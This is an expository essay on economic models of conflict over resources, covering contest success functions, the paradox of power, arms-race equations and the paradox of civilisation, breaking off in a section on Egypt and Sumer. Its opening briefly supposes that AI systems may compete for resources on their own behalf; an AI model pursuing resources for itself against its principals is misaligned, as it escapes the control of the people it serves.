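# Prosperity and defence in competition between groups of humans and AI systems

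## The question, and the basic models of conflict over resources

Groups that want the same land, water, markets or energy have to divide what they own between consuming it, investing it to have more next year, and spending it on soldiers, walls and weapons. A group here is any set of humans, AI systems or both, such as a village or a state, that pools its resources and acts as one party towards outsiders. Economists and political scientists have long asked whether a group that spends mostly on prosperity will lose to a neighbour that spends mostly on arms. Most of the models they built to answer this question can be explained with small numbers. Advanced AI raises the question again because it may multiply both what a society can produce and what an attacker can do with a given budget, and the two may not grow together. AI systems may also come to compete for resources on their own behalf,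 rather than only being used as tools by other competitors.

Suppose a rich group with irrigated fields and full granaries keeps only a few guards, while its poorer neighbour is well armed. The rich group could lose in three ways. It might survive with a smaller share of the land and the harvest, perhaps still comfortably. The neighbour might destroy it by killing or absorbing its members, leaving it no later chance to benefit from its greater wealth. Or the rich group might arm and the neighbour respond in kind, so that both waste their resources, including the grain that feeds their armies, without moving the border.

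Any of these outcomes can easily occur without the others. A society can keep all its land while wasting half its income on guards, and one that spends nothing on arms can be wiped out in a single bad season. The claim that prosperity "loses" is therefore unclear unless we specify whether it concerns share, survival or waste.

### From effort to outcome

The standard tool is the contest success function, a formula that turns the two sides' fighting efforts into results. If the efforts are F1 and F2, side 1 gets

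p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

and side 2 gets the rest. The economist Gordon Tullock used this form for contests over political favours. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea covers battles, elections, strikes, lawsuits and even rivalry between siblings.

The exponent m, called the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a lead in effort turns into a lead in results. Suppose side 1 puts in 30 and side 2 puts in 10. Side 1 wins 63% at m = 0.5, 75% at m = 1, 90% at m = 2, and about 99% at m = 4. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, explain that the higher m is, the less luck affects whether the side with the bigger arsenal wins.

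Hirshleifer allows p1, here 75%, to be either a share of the prize or a chance of winning all of it. The arithmetic is identical, but the difference matters to a weakly defended group. If its 25% is a share, it keeps a quarter of the harvest for certain, whereas if it is a chance, the group keeps nothing three times out of four, which may threaten its survival.

Decisiveness matters more when the contest repeats. Suppose two groups start with 60 and 40 units of wealth, both always put the same fraction into fighting, and the total of 100 is divided again after every round according to the formula. The ratio between them in the next round is the present ratio raised to the power m. At m = 1 the 60–40 split lasts forever. At m = 2 the leader holds about 69 after one round, 84 after two and 96 after three. At m = 0.5 the leader's holding falls to about 55, then 53, then 51. Hirshleifer (2000),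 in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict*, reached the same conclusion in more general terms: winning makes further wins easier, so in the long run one side probably dominates unless decisiveness is fairly low. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) adds that several independent groups can coexist with no ruler above them only if their incomes also stay above the minimum they need to survive. Papazyan (2026) modelled many family lines that accumulate power over generations, and found that in large societies power and resources generally end up with a few if nothing checks the competition.

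The ratio formula has an awkward feature. A group that spends nothing loses everything to any rival with a single spear, and two unarmed neighbours can never stay at peace, since whoever buys the first spear jumps from half the prize to all of it. Hirshleifer counted this as a crucial flaw in his 1989 paper, because unarmed peace and surrender do sometimes happen. His alternative makes the result depend on the difference between the efforts:

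p1 = 1 / (1 + e^(s(F2 − F1)))

where s sets how much each extra unit of force counts. In one of his examples s is 0.04, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The keener side spends about 66, the other spends nothing and still keeps about 7% of the prize, and neither wants to change. When both value it at 100, neither arms at all. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form suited places with refuges, poor information and tired victors. How much an unarmed rich group stands to lose therefore depends partly on its terrain, before anyone has said a word about its wealth.

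### Guns, butter and waste

In a guns-versus-butter model, a group divides its resources between fighting and production, so a group with resources R that puts F into fighting has R − F left to produce with. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace the idea to Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1954 was apparently the first economist to model the choice between producing goods and seizing them. In *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, Powell modelled two states that repeatedly decide how to divide their resources and whether to attack, and derived conditions under which an equilibrium with no attack exists. In models of this kind, the richer side does not necessarily dominate, because the poorer side often fights harder and improves its relative position, a result known as the paradox of power.

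An even simpler model, with no production, also shows the waste. Two sides contest a prize worth 100 at m = 1, and each chooses its spending on arms to maximise its winnings minus that spending. Each spends 25, because beyond that point one more unit of spending would win less than one more unit of the prize. They split the prize evenly, as they would have done unarmed, but together they have spent half its value on arms. Spending rises when the contest is more decisive, reaching 37.5 for each side at m = 1.5.

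The size of these costs depends partly on what one counts. In *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026) count arming, lobbying and litigation, whether or not open fighting follows, and argue that the total far exceeds the usual estimates of the economic losses from distortions caused by taxes and trade barriers. They add that law, capable government and shared norms can greatly reduce the cost, so the half in the example above is not fixed.

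### The security dilemma and the offence-defence balance

The outcome in that example can be the same even if both sides want only to keep what they have. The classic explanation, from Jervis (1978), *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, is that many of the measures a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Bars on a window alarm only burglars, but a navy big enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

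The severity of the dilemma depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of defence. Jervis asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. They were answering critics who said that the concept had no agreed definition and could not be measured.

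The contest formula can absorb the idea. Give the defender's effort D a weight w and the attacker's effort A a weight 1 − w, so that the defender's chance is

wD^m / (wD^m + (1 − w)A^m)

With w = 0.75, a defender who spends 10 against an attacker's 30 has even odds at m = 1 but only a one in four chance of winning at m = 2. An advantage that is enough in a noisy contest can be too small in a decisive one, so judging the rich group's prospects requires knowing both w and m.

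Prosperity protects a group only if the group has time to turn it into military strength, and Jervis also saw that this time depends on the balance between attack and defence. A state that is hard to conquer can wait until a rival's intentions are clear, and arm just before the war or even after it has begun. Where attack has the advantage, even large states with strong economies cannot count on having time to arm, because the war will be over before their factories' output reaches the army.

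Beliefs about the balance can be badly wrong. Before 1914 most European decision makers expected a short war with fairly low losses, in which whoever moved first would gain a great deal. Trenches and machine guns then gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. The balance may also depend on how much is spent. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* examines simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both, growing investment favours the attacker while spending is low and the defender once it is high. Even a single weapon's effect on the balance tends to depend on how it is used and supplied. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, conclude that drones can strengthen Taiwan's defence, provided that Taiwan buys them cheaply, can keep producing them, adapts its doctrine and learns to counter the other side's drones.

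### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, tried to write the spiral down as a pair of equations. Let x and y be the two sides' levels of arms, and x' and y' the speed at which those levels change:

x' = ky − ax + g

y' = lx − by + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b stand for fatigue and expense, which pull spending down, and g and h are grievances that push it up regardless of what the rival does. The system settles if ab is greater than kl, but not if ab is smaller.

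When a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, both sides settle at 20 if k = l = 0.5, and at 100 if k = l = 0.9. If k = l = 1.1, they never settle. Starting from 20 each, they are above 220 after ten units of time and still rising. A modest increase in nervousness, with grievances unchanged, can therefore turn an expensive peace into a runaway race. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* point out that in the unstable case, two sides can race even if their grievances are negative and neither wants anything from the other. With g = h = −10 and k = l = 1.1, they disarm if both begin below 100 and escalate if both begin above it. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intent is defensiveness.

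The offence-defence balance affects how strongly states respond to each other's increases. Jervis argued that when defence is cheap, a state can restore its safety with a smaller increase than the one that alarmed it, and its rival will respond with a smaller increase still. This corresponds to low values of k and l in Richardson's model.

The equations have a patchy record against data. Richardson tried them on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted the yearly increase against the total, the four points lay almost perfectly on a straight line, as the model predicts. But four points are very few, and he had combined the two alliances' budgets and assumed the same coefficients for both. Smith (2020) notes in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that pressures inside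 each country could produce growth of the same shape without any reaction to the rival.

Smith reports that most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of this type in military spending over time. India and Pakistan looked like the best case, with a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but it broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues, in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, used data on the 1998–2000 war between Ethiopia and Eritrea and found that one of the model's important predictions failed. Part of the trouble is that nobody is sure what x measures. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, redefined it as threats minus co-operation, to allow for trade, travel and correspondence. This is sensible, but it makes the model harder to define precisely. The stability condition is best taken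 as an account of how an arms race can escalate out of control, and it is a poor guide to what any particular pair of states will spend.

### Choice and selection

Smith quotes Richardson as describing his equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The contest models above instead assume that each side works out its best effort given the other's. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of efforts where neither side could do better by changing only its own.

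A model of evolutionary selection requires no such reasoning, only groups with different habits, some way for the habits to persist, and a tendency for groups that do better than their rivals to grow or attract imitators. The better-adapted group then spreads even if nobody in it ever chose well. Some theorists apply this model to whole societies that expand by conquest. "Better-adapted" here means better at outdoing rivals, not necessarily better off.

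The contest over a prize of 100 at m = 1 shows the difference. Two reasoning sides spend 25 each and clear 25 each. If one doubles its spending to 50, it takes two-thirds of the prize but clears only about 17 after costs, while its rival clears about 8. It has hurt itself, but it has hurt its rival more. A reasoning side would never do this, but if strategies spread by doing better than a rival's, heavy spending spreads. The process stops when both sides spend 50 and fighting uses up the entire prize. A side that then cut its spending to 40 would clear about 4 instead of 0, but it would still fall behind its rival, which would clear almost 6.

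Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, analysed this kind of spite in general and showed that the efforts that survive selection differ from the Nash equilibrium efforts and can add up to more than the prize is worth. At m = 1.5, the calculation above gives efforts of 75 each, or 150 in total for a prize of 100. Leininger, in *Is it really overdissipation?*, stresses the contrast with rational players, whose combined effort is less than the value of the prize in an equilibrium where each chooses a definite effort.

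Spite is most advantageous when the damage falls on a single rival. srconstantin (2019), in *Is Stupidity Strength?*, observes that an animal that eats a mouthful takes it from every other animal, whereas only two rams can butt heads at once, and so expects selection to produce too much investment in fighting specifically. The numbers are consistent with this. If ten groups contest the same prize of 100 at m = 1, reasoning groups spend 9 each, and selection raises this only to 10. When two neighbours compete only with each other, selection doubles what they spend.

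## A rich side and a poor side choosing between production and fighting

The contest over a prize of 100 left out where the prize comes from. In many real conflicts, the two sides fight over what they themselves produce, so every unit they put into weapons also makes the prize smaller. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) examines which side gains in such a conflict when one starts richer than the other. The poorer side often gains on the richer one, because it has good reason to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. Hirshleifer calls this the paradox of power because one would expect the strong to grow stronger.

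### The model

Each side starts with resources R and splits them between productive effort E and fighting effort F:

R1 = E1 + F1

R2 = E2 + F2

In the simplest version, everything that both sides produce goes into one pool, I = E1 + E2, and the contest success function divides the pool according to fighting effort. Side 1 gets a share p1 and side 2 a share p2, so their incomes are p1 × I and p2 × I. Pooling means that nothing either side produces is safe from the other. For example, a 50% share can mean that each side keeps half of its own output and seizes half of the other's.

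Suppose side 1 considers moving one more unit from the fields to the army. The pool shrinks by one unit, and side 1 bears only its own share of that loss, p1. In return its share of the whole pool rises, by m × p1 × p2 / F1 for each unit of the pool. Side 1 stops adding soldiers when the gain no longer exceeds the loss:

m × p1 × p2 × I / F1 = p1, so F1 = m × p2 × I

The same reasoning gives F2 = m × p1 × I for side 2. Together these say that whichever side has the smaller share should be fighting harder. But the side that fights harder always gets the larger share, so the only way to satisfy both conditions is for the two efforts to be equal. Each side then gets half the pool, and with R for the two sides' total resources, each spends

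F = mR / 2(1 + m)

and ends up with an income of R / 2(1 + m). The original division of resources has dropped out completely.

If m = 1 and the two sides start with resources of 100 and 60, each spends 40 on fighting, so the rich side produces 60 and the poor side 20. They split the pool of 80 evenly and end with 40 each. The rich side began with 63% of the resources and ends with 50% of the income.

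Both sides, however, are poorer than they would have been if property had been secure. With secure property, the poor side would have had 60 to live on. The paradox of power concerns relative position, which a side can improve while becoming poorer. At m = 1, the poor side gains in absolute terms only if it starts with less than a third of what the rich side has.

The formula also implies that, at m = 1, one extra unit of resources on either side adds a quarter of a unit to each side's income and a quarter of a unit to each side's arms. A group that invests in growth therefore supplies the whole investment, but its rival benefits equally.

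### When the poor side runs out of resources

According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the two sides can spend equally on fighting only if the poor side has at least m / (2 + m) of the rich side's resources. This limit is a third at m = 1 and two-thirds at m = 4. Below it, the poor side puts everything into fighting and produces nothing.

Suppose the sides start with 100 and 20. At m = 1 the formula would have each of them spend 30, which the poor side cannot afford. It spends all 20, the rich side's best answer is 29, and the pool is the 71 that the rich side still produces. The poor side gets 29 of this and the rich side 42. Other values of m give very different results from the same start:

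| Decisiveness m | Rich side spends on fighting | Poor side spends on fighting | Rich side ends with | Poor side ends with | Rich side's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 1 | 29 | 20 | 42 | 29 | 59% |
| 2 | 34 | 20 | 49 | 17 | 74% |
| 4 | 33 | 20 | 59 | 8 | 88% |

The rich side starts with 83% of the resources. Its relative position worsens in the first three rows and improves in the last, and it breaks even at about m = 3.1. This matches Hirshleifer's exception to the paradox, that the richer side gains relatively only when the contest is decisive enough. Hirshleifer called the paradox strong when the two sides' incomes end up equal, and weak when the gap narrows without closing.

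Even in the last row, the rich side has much less than the 100 it could have produced in safety. Decisiveness helps it stay ahead of the poor side far more than it helps it maintain its standard of living.

### Why the poor side fights harder

When the sides start with 100 and 60 and each spends 40 on fighting, the poor side gives up two-thirds of its resources and the rich side only 40%. The poor side gives up a larger fraction because it contributes little to the pool but can win a share of all of it. The rich side also has a reason to fight, but most of what it can win is what it produced itself.

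The effect is stronger when the two sides differ in skill instead of resources. Suppose both sides have 100 units of resources, but side 1 makes four units of goods from each unit of effort while side 2 makes one. At m = 1 the skilled side spends 42 on fighting and the unskilled side 83, because the skilled side gives up four times as many goods for each soldier. The skilled side makes 233 of the 250 units produced but keeps only 83, a third of the total. The unskilled side ends with 167, compared with the 100 it would have had if property had been secure. Garfinkel and Skaperdas list among the field's main results that a party's share can fall as its productivity rises. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* illustrates the same idea with the advice to "raise less corn and raise more hell", given to Kansas farmers by Mary Lease, an agrarian campaigner of the 1890s.

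Lease was talking about politics, and Hirshleifer thought that the paradox explains why political struggles often move income from the rich to the poor. The model suits politics quite well, because one person's vote or day of protest counts for about as much as another's, but it may not suit war. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* point out that the equal outcome is unsurprising, because it is practically built into the model. The formula treats a unit of fighting effort as equally effective whoever supplies it, so a very poor country can fight as well as a very rich one.

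Suppose the sides again have 100 and 60 at m = 1, but the rich side has better weapons, so each unit it puts into fighting counts four times as much. The rich side now puts only 27 into fighting and the poor side 53, and they end with 53 and 27. The rich side's lead has grown slightly, from a ratio of about 1.7 to about 2. To keep its original lead, it needs weapons about 2.8 times as effective as its rival's, which is the square of its lead in resources. A group whose wealth comes with better technology may well have that kind of advantage, but a group that is rich only in grain probably does not.

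The paradox also depends on the poor side having enough money to compete. The lecture notes work through a contest over a prize that neither country owns yet, such as an oilfield. With a prize of 100 at m = 1, both countries gain equally as long as the poorer one has at least 25 to spend. If it has only 9, it spends all of it and the rich country spends 21. After costs, the poor country gains 21 and the rich one gains 49. If both countries are short of money, with 20 and 10 for example, each spends everything and their gains are proportional to their wealth, two to one.

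The simplest version also assumes that the value of each side's work doesn't depend on what the other side does. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that the equal outcome may not hold when the two sides' efforts complement each other in production, as when one side mines the ore that the other smelts.

### When one side takes over

All this describes a single round. In his later papers Hirshleifer considered whether such a contest can go on indefinitely. He called this situation anarchy, meaning only that nobody rules over the contestants. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* includes international rivalry in this class, along with Chicago gang wars, miners defending their claims in the California gold rush, and male elephant seals fighting over females. These can all be orderly, with recognised territories and few surprises. The order can break down into a hierarchy with one side on top, or into what Hirshleifer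 called amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes what they find on the move, as fish do in the open sea.

Low decisiveness is one of the two conditions for anarchy to last, and the example of the rich and poor sides above illustrates why. Suppose each side's resources for the next round are its income multiplied by a common rate of growth, and both sides look only one round ahead. If the rich side starts with a lead of 5 to 1 and decisiveness is low (m = 2), its lead falls to 2.9 to 1, then 1.6 to 1, and then vanishes. At m = 4, the same lead grows to 7.2 to 1, then 10.9, then 16.6, and levels off only at about 235 to 1, which leaves the poor side with a negligible share of the resources.

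In this version of the model, any lead shrinks when m is below 3, but a large enough lead grows when m is above 3. At m = 4, the lead must be more than about 2.2 to 1 to grow. When both sides always put the same fraction of their wealth into fighting, as in the earlier example of repeated contests, a lead grows at any m above 1. The difference comes entirely from the poor side's ability to fight harder when it falls behind. The exact threshold changes with the details of the model, so it is only a rough guide, but a group that can raise its effort when it is losing is much harder to eliminate than one that always commits the same fraction.

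The other condition is that each side's income stays above what it needs to survive, and even equal sides can fail to meet it. Two sides that start with 100 each end a round with 50 each at m = 1, but with only 20 each at m = 4, where the contest is more decisive. If each needs 30 to feed its people, both starve at m = 4, although neither has beaten the other.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas argue that a side that cares a great deal about the future may choose open war even though a settlement would leave it better off today, because a victory now weakens the rival for many years, while a settlement has to be renewed repeatedly.

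### The paradox in the laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model on people. They ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects and found support for the paradox of power. This is useful evidence because the calculation the model assumes each side makes is not obvious, and people might have fought out of anger or refused to fight at all.

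These experiments are evidence about people's choices but not about the technology of conflict, because the experimenter chooses the formula that turns effort into results. They can show that poor players fight harder when the formula makes this worthwhile, but not that real wars follow the formula or how decisive real wars are. The table above suggests that who gains depends largely on how decisive wars are. When Garfinkel and Skaperdas surveyed the field in 2007, they knew of no empirical estimates of these formulas.

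### Attackers and defenders

In Hirshleifer's model, each side tries to take the other's output while defending its own. But a rich group may only want to be left alone. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025) model this situation in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*. An attacker and a defender each divide their resources between production and fighting, in a contest with m = 1. The attacker always keeps its own output and, if it wins, also takes all of the defender's. If the defender wins, it only keeps what it produced.

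Suppose the defender has 100 units of resources and a given amount of fighting effort takes the same resources from either side. In equilibrium, the defender puts 28 units into fighting and the attacker puts in 17. The defender produces 72 units of goods with the rest and has a 62% chance of keeping them, so it can expect to end with about 45. The attacker can expect to seize 28 units of goods for the 17 it used.

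The defender spends more because each unit it spends comes out of goods it might have lost anyway, whereas the attacker spends goods it would certainly have kept. Chowdhury and Topolyan state that the defender outspends the attacker only if its cost per unit of effort is less than three-quarters of the attacker's. That figure rests on a formula for the attacker's effort that does not follow from the paper's equilibrium conditions. Solved correctly, those conditions imply that the defender puts in more effort whenever its unit cost is less than twice the attacker's.

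The attacker's wealth doesn't affect these numbers as long as it has at least 17 units. A poorer attacker gives up production altogether, like the poor side in Hirshleifer's model. If the attacker has 1 unit of resources and the defender has 8, the attacker spends its only unit on fighting and the defender spends 2. The attacker wins one time in three, so it takes 2 units on average, twice what it would have had by working. Chowdhury and Topolyan have in mind bandits, mercenaries and hackers who live entirely from attacks.

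They also apply the model to Ukraine, which spent 34% of its GDP on its military in 2024 against Russia's 7.1%. This example gives the model less support than it seems to, because the model's result concerns the amount of effort, and Russia spent more than twice as much money. The percentages show that the smaller economy devoted a larger share of its output to its military, which Hirshleifer's model predicts without distinguishing between attack and defence.

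A prosperous defender fares better here than in the pooled model. Its chance of holding out stays at 62% however rich it becomes, even though a richer defender attracts a stronger attack. It can expect to keep about 45% of every extra unit of resources, so it still gains from growth.

Psychologists use an even simpler contest in their experiments. Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues (2024), in *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict*, give an attacker and a defender 20 units each. If the attacker spends more than the defender, it takes whatever the defender has left. Otherwise, both keep what they have not spent. A one-unit lead decides the outcome, so the contest is as decisive as possible.

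No fixed plan works in such a game, because an attacker can beat a predictable defender by spending one unit more. Fully rational players would therefore vary their spending at random. On average, the attacker would spend 5.0 units and the defender 7.0. The attacker would spend nothing in 40% of rounds, and the defender in only 5%. The attacker would win about one round in three. On average, the attacker would end with 20 units, no better than if it had never attacked, and the defender would end with 8, which is 12 fewer than it would have without the threat of attack.

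Real players often depart from these averages. Chowdhury and Topolyan describe an earlier experiment in which defenders spent more than attackers, which the experimenters attributed to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. In other experiments, people who had more empathy or made decisions more cautiously attacked less often, but neither trait explained how much people spent on defence. This makes sense if people defend themselves mostly because they are threatened, while their decision to attack depends largely on character.

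Reddmann and colleagues then added production. A player who invests at least a certain minimum receives a fixed reward, and a successful attacker also takes the defender's reward. With the experiment's values, if both sides played rationally, adding production would raise the attacker's average earnings from 20 to 33 but the defender's only from 8 to 11. Average spending on attack would hardly change, while average spending on defence would fall from 7.0 to 5.8 because the defender's 20 units now have to cover production as well.

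When the minimum investment is low, the defender has enough resources for both production and a full defence, and attackers lose interest. When it is high, the defender has to choose, and a defender who chooses production becomes an easy target, so attacks become more frequent and stronger. With human players, the chance to produce reduced spending on conflict, but attacks continued and forced defenders to divert resources from production to defence. When production was difficult, the wealth gap between attackers and defenders widened.

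Both players in these experiments start with the same 20 units, so the results are evidence about the roles of attacker and defender, but only weak evidence about rich and poor sides. They do suggest that prosperity is dangerous mainly when achieving it leaves too little for defence. A group that can become rich using few of its resources therefore has less to fear than one that must put nearly all of them into production.

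### From individuals to groups

So far each side has been a single decision maker. A real group has to persuade or compel its members to contribute, and those members also compete with one another. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models members of a group as fighting over how to divide its resources while cooperating against other groups.

The paradox holds within a group because less productive members give up less when they spend their time fighting over the proceeds. It fails between groups because a more productive group can mobilise resources for an external conflict more easily, and this outweighs the advantage the poorer group has in giving up less production to fight. Cruz and Torrens use the model to explain why unproductive people can live well compared with productive ones, while more developed societies usually defeat and conquer less developed ones.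 How well the second claim fits the record of actual wars is a separate question.

In an extension of their model, groups whose members differ more in productivity may have an advantage in external conflict. A society that spreads skill and opportunity evenly might then be at a disadvantage against a less equal rival with the same total resources, though this is only a theoretical possibility.

*Internal v. External Rent-seeking with In-group Inequality and Public Good Provision* (Bakshi and Dasgupta, 2021) reaches a different conclusion about what happens inside groups. It models two communities that compete for a resource such as mineral revenue or foreign aid, while the members of each compete over their community's share. Every member can also contribute to something the whole community enjoys, such as a temple, a festival or a park. In this model the paradox fails at both levels, because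 better-endowed members do better in the internal contest and better-endowed communities do better in the external one.

In each community the rich pay for most of the shared good, such as a temple or a park, so a poorer member who takes from them also loses some of it. As members who are neither rich nor poor grow wealthier, they care more about the shared good, so they become less keen to take from their rich neighbours and keener to take from the other community. A more prosperous middle class can therefore make the community more aggressive abroad. It does not necessarily bring peace at home, because whatever the community wins from outside gives its members more to fight over.

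Bakshi and Dasgupta also question the argument that the poor give up little by fighting. It holds only if people who are bad at producing are not equally bad at fighting, but modern armies need skilled technicians, and lobbying needs good lawyers. It also requires that the rich are rich because they work productively. An heir living on rents gives up no more by going to war than a labourer does, and perhaps less. Bakshi and Dasgupta cite the historian Eric Hobsbawm on British volunteers for the South African War of 1899–1902. Working-class enlistment rose and fell with unemployment, as expected if men compare a soldier's pay with what they could earn at home, but lower-middle-class enlistment did not follow unemployment.

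## Egypt and Sumer as settlements that had to protect their surplus

Most of the contests above last a single round, so neither side can dig a canal or build a wall that is useful only later. The first farming villages had to decide whether to make such investments. *The Paradox of Civilization* (Dal Bó, Hernández-Lagos and Mazzuca, 2021) models a village that can raise its future harvests, but doing so makes it a better target for raiders. The paradox is that a society needs a surplus to build cities and monuments, but the surplus attracts attack, and the danger of attack discourages people from producing it.

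Suppose a village's land will yield 100 next year, and the village has an 80% chance of still holding it. Its expected harvest is 80. Irrigation would use resources worth 20 and raise the yield to 150, but the larger harvest would attract raids that cut the chance of holding the land to 60%. The expected harvest would then be 90, or 70 after subtracting the resources used, so the village does better to leave the land as it is. If it irrigates and also builds a wall with resources worth 10, and the wall raises the chance to 90%, the expected harvest is 135, or 105 after subtracting the resources used for both.

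If the village builds only the canals, it loses 10. If it builds only the wall, it gains at most 10, even if the wall makes the unirrigated land perfectly safe. If it builds both, it gains 25. Economists call such investments complements, because each makes the other more valuable.

People have long observed that wealth attracts attack. Thucydides thought that the early Greeks farmed no more land than they needed because they never knew when an invader might take everything. Many archaeologists, following V. Gordon Childe in the 1930s, explained the first civilisations by their exceptional land and water. Dal Bó and colleagues object that good land is also worth stealing, and that views like Thucydides' cannot explain how civilisation began.

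### The model

A settler, such as a farming village, has an income v1, which it divides between consumption, irrigation and defence. Each unit it puts into irrigation, i, adds ρ units to its income in the next period:

v2 = v1 + ρ × i

A defence of strength d requires d / κ in resources, where κ is the settler's defence capability. κ is high where a desert or a steep hill wears attackers down before they arrive. The settler consumes what is left, v1 − d / κ − i.

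A challenger, such as a tribe of herders, sees what the settler has done and chooses how much effort, a, to put into an attack. The settler keeps the land with chance d / (d + a), which is the contest success function with m = 1. If the challenger wins, it gets the land and the next period's income. Its best attack is

a = √(d × v2) − d

as long as d is less than v2. Once d reaches v2, an attack would cost more than it could win, so the challenger stays at home.

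When the challenger attacks in this way, the settler's chance of keeping the land is √(d / v2). With a defence of 25 and a future income of 100, the chance is 50%. If irrigation raises the future income to 225 and the defence stays at 25, the chance falls to 33%. *Failed states and the paradox of civilisation* (Dal Bó, Hernandez-Lagos and Mazzuca, 2016) distinguishes this from the security dilemma, in which a state provokes its neighbours by arming. Here the settler brings on an attack by growing richer, although it threatens nobody.

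### When the terrain fixes the defences

Suppose the settler has an income of 100 and a defence capability of 1, and does not irrigate. It does best to spend 25 on defence. The challenger also puts in 25, so the settler has a 50% chance of keeping its land. If the settler's income doubles to 200, both sides double their effort and the chance stays at 50%, so wealth makes the settler no safer, as in Chowdhury and Topolyan's model.

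With the same numbers, the settler may refuse to irrigate. It has a 50% chance of keeping each unit of future income and spends 0.25 defending it, so the unit is worth only 0.25. A canal that costs 1 and returns 3 is therefore worth 0.75, and the settler does not dig it. The canal would have to return more than 4. The required return falls to 2 when κ is 2, and to about 1.3 when κ is 4. Initial income does not affect these thresholds, so a settler that starts out richer needs the same return.

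Dal Bó and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. This table uses the names from their 2016 article, and its numbers follow from the model for a settler with an income of 100.

| Outcome | κ | ρ | Spent on defence | Spent on irrigation | Challenger's effort | Chance of keeping the land | Next income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed state | 1 | 3 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 50% | 100 |
| Order without prosperity | 4 | 1.2 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 |
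| Prosperity without order | 1 | 9 | 56 | 44 | 111 | 33% | 500 |
| Civilisation | 4 | 3 | 57 | 43 | 0 | 100% | 229 |

The settler in the second row is safe because it stays poor. A canal would return 1.2 for each unit spent, but guarding that 1.2 would take another 0.3, so the canal isn't worth building. The 2016 article calls this "backwardness by design". Its example is South Carolina just before American independence, where a minister reported that rich men were afraid to clear the province's best land because bandits would prey on them.

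In the third row, the return is so high that the settler irrigates despite the danger, as the Anglo-Saxons kept investing under threat from the Vikings. The settler loses its land two times out of three but still prefers this gamble to staying poor. (The paper's appendix gives a much smaller attack for this case, apparently because it mistakenly uses the settler's income before irrigation instead of after.)

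Dal Bó and colleagues measure success by "civilisation potential", the extra income from investment multiplied by the chance of keeping it. By this measure the third row scores 133 and the fourth 129, although the settler in the fourth row is completely safe. The measure equates a one in three chance of great wealth with a certain, moderate gain, which makes sense for an investor with many villages but not for people who live in one. The settler in the model also cares only about its average consumption, and it consumes nothing in the first period whenever it irrigates. A real village would have to feed itself first, and would probably put more into defence.

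The finding that wealth brings no extra security also depends on the challenger having no budget limit, so that it can always raise as large an attack as the prize justifies. Dal Bó and colleagues left out a limit to keep the mathematics simple, and thought that this lost nothing important. But if the raiders could never put more than 25 into an attack, a settler with an income of 400 and κ = 1 would spend 75 on defence and keep its land three times out of four, instead of half the time. Growing richer can therefore make a society safer from a small tribe of herders, but not from a rival that can borrow, recruit allies or promise its soldiers a share of the loot.

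### When the settler can build defences

The second version of the model adds an earlier period in which the settler can spend m on walls. The walls raise its defence capability from κ to κ + m, but only from the next period. If the challenger wins in the meantime, it inherits the walls. A half-built wall therefore attracts attack, as a canal does, and a poor settler builds neither walls nor canals.

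Suppose κ starts at 1 and irrigation returns 1.5, far below the return of 4 that the settler would need without walls. If the settler's income is below 16, it builds nothing. Between 16 and about 27, it builds walls but does not irrigate behind them. Above 27, it builds stronger walls and irrigates once they are finished. With an income of 100, it spends about 7 on walls and 53 on defending itself while it builds them, and the challenger attacks with 53 instead of the 31 it would otherwise have used. The settler survives this period half the time. If it does, its κ rises to about 8, so it can deter attack completely by spending 26 on defence and put the other 74 into irrigation, which raises its income to 211.

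Dal Bó and colleagues attribute the need for a high initial income mainly to the danger of the waiting period. It is equally important that a given improvement in κ costs the same however much wealth it protects. If the cost of walls rose in proportion to income, a rich settler would have no more reason to build them than a poor one. The assumption of a fixed cost is roughly reasonable for real walls, because a city with four times the area needs a wall only twice as long.

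### The evidence from Egypt and Sumer

Irrigation made farming highly productive in Egypt and in Sumer, the southern part of Mesopotamia. Egyptian farmers trapped the Nile's floodwater in basins and could harvest between 12 and 24 grains for each one they sowed. In Mesopotamia, reservoirs and canals may have raised barley production tenfold. Both places therefore had a high ρ in the model.

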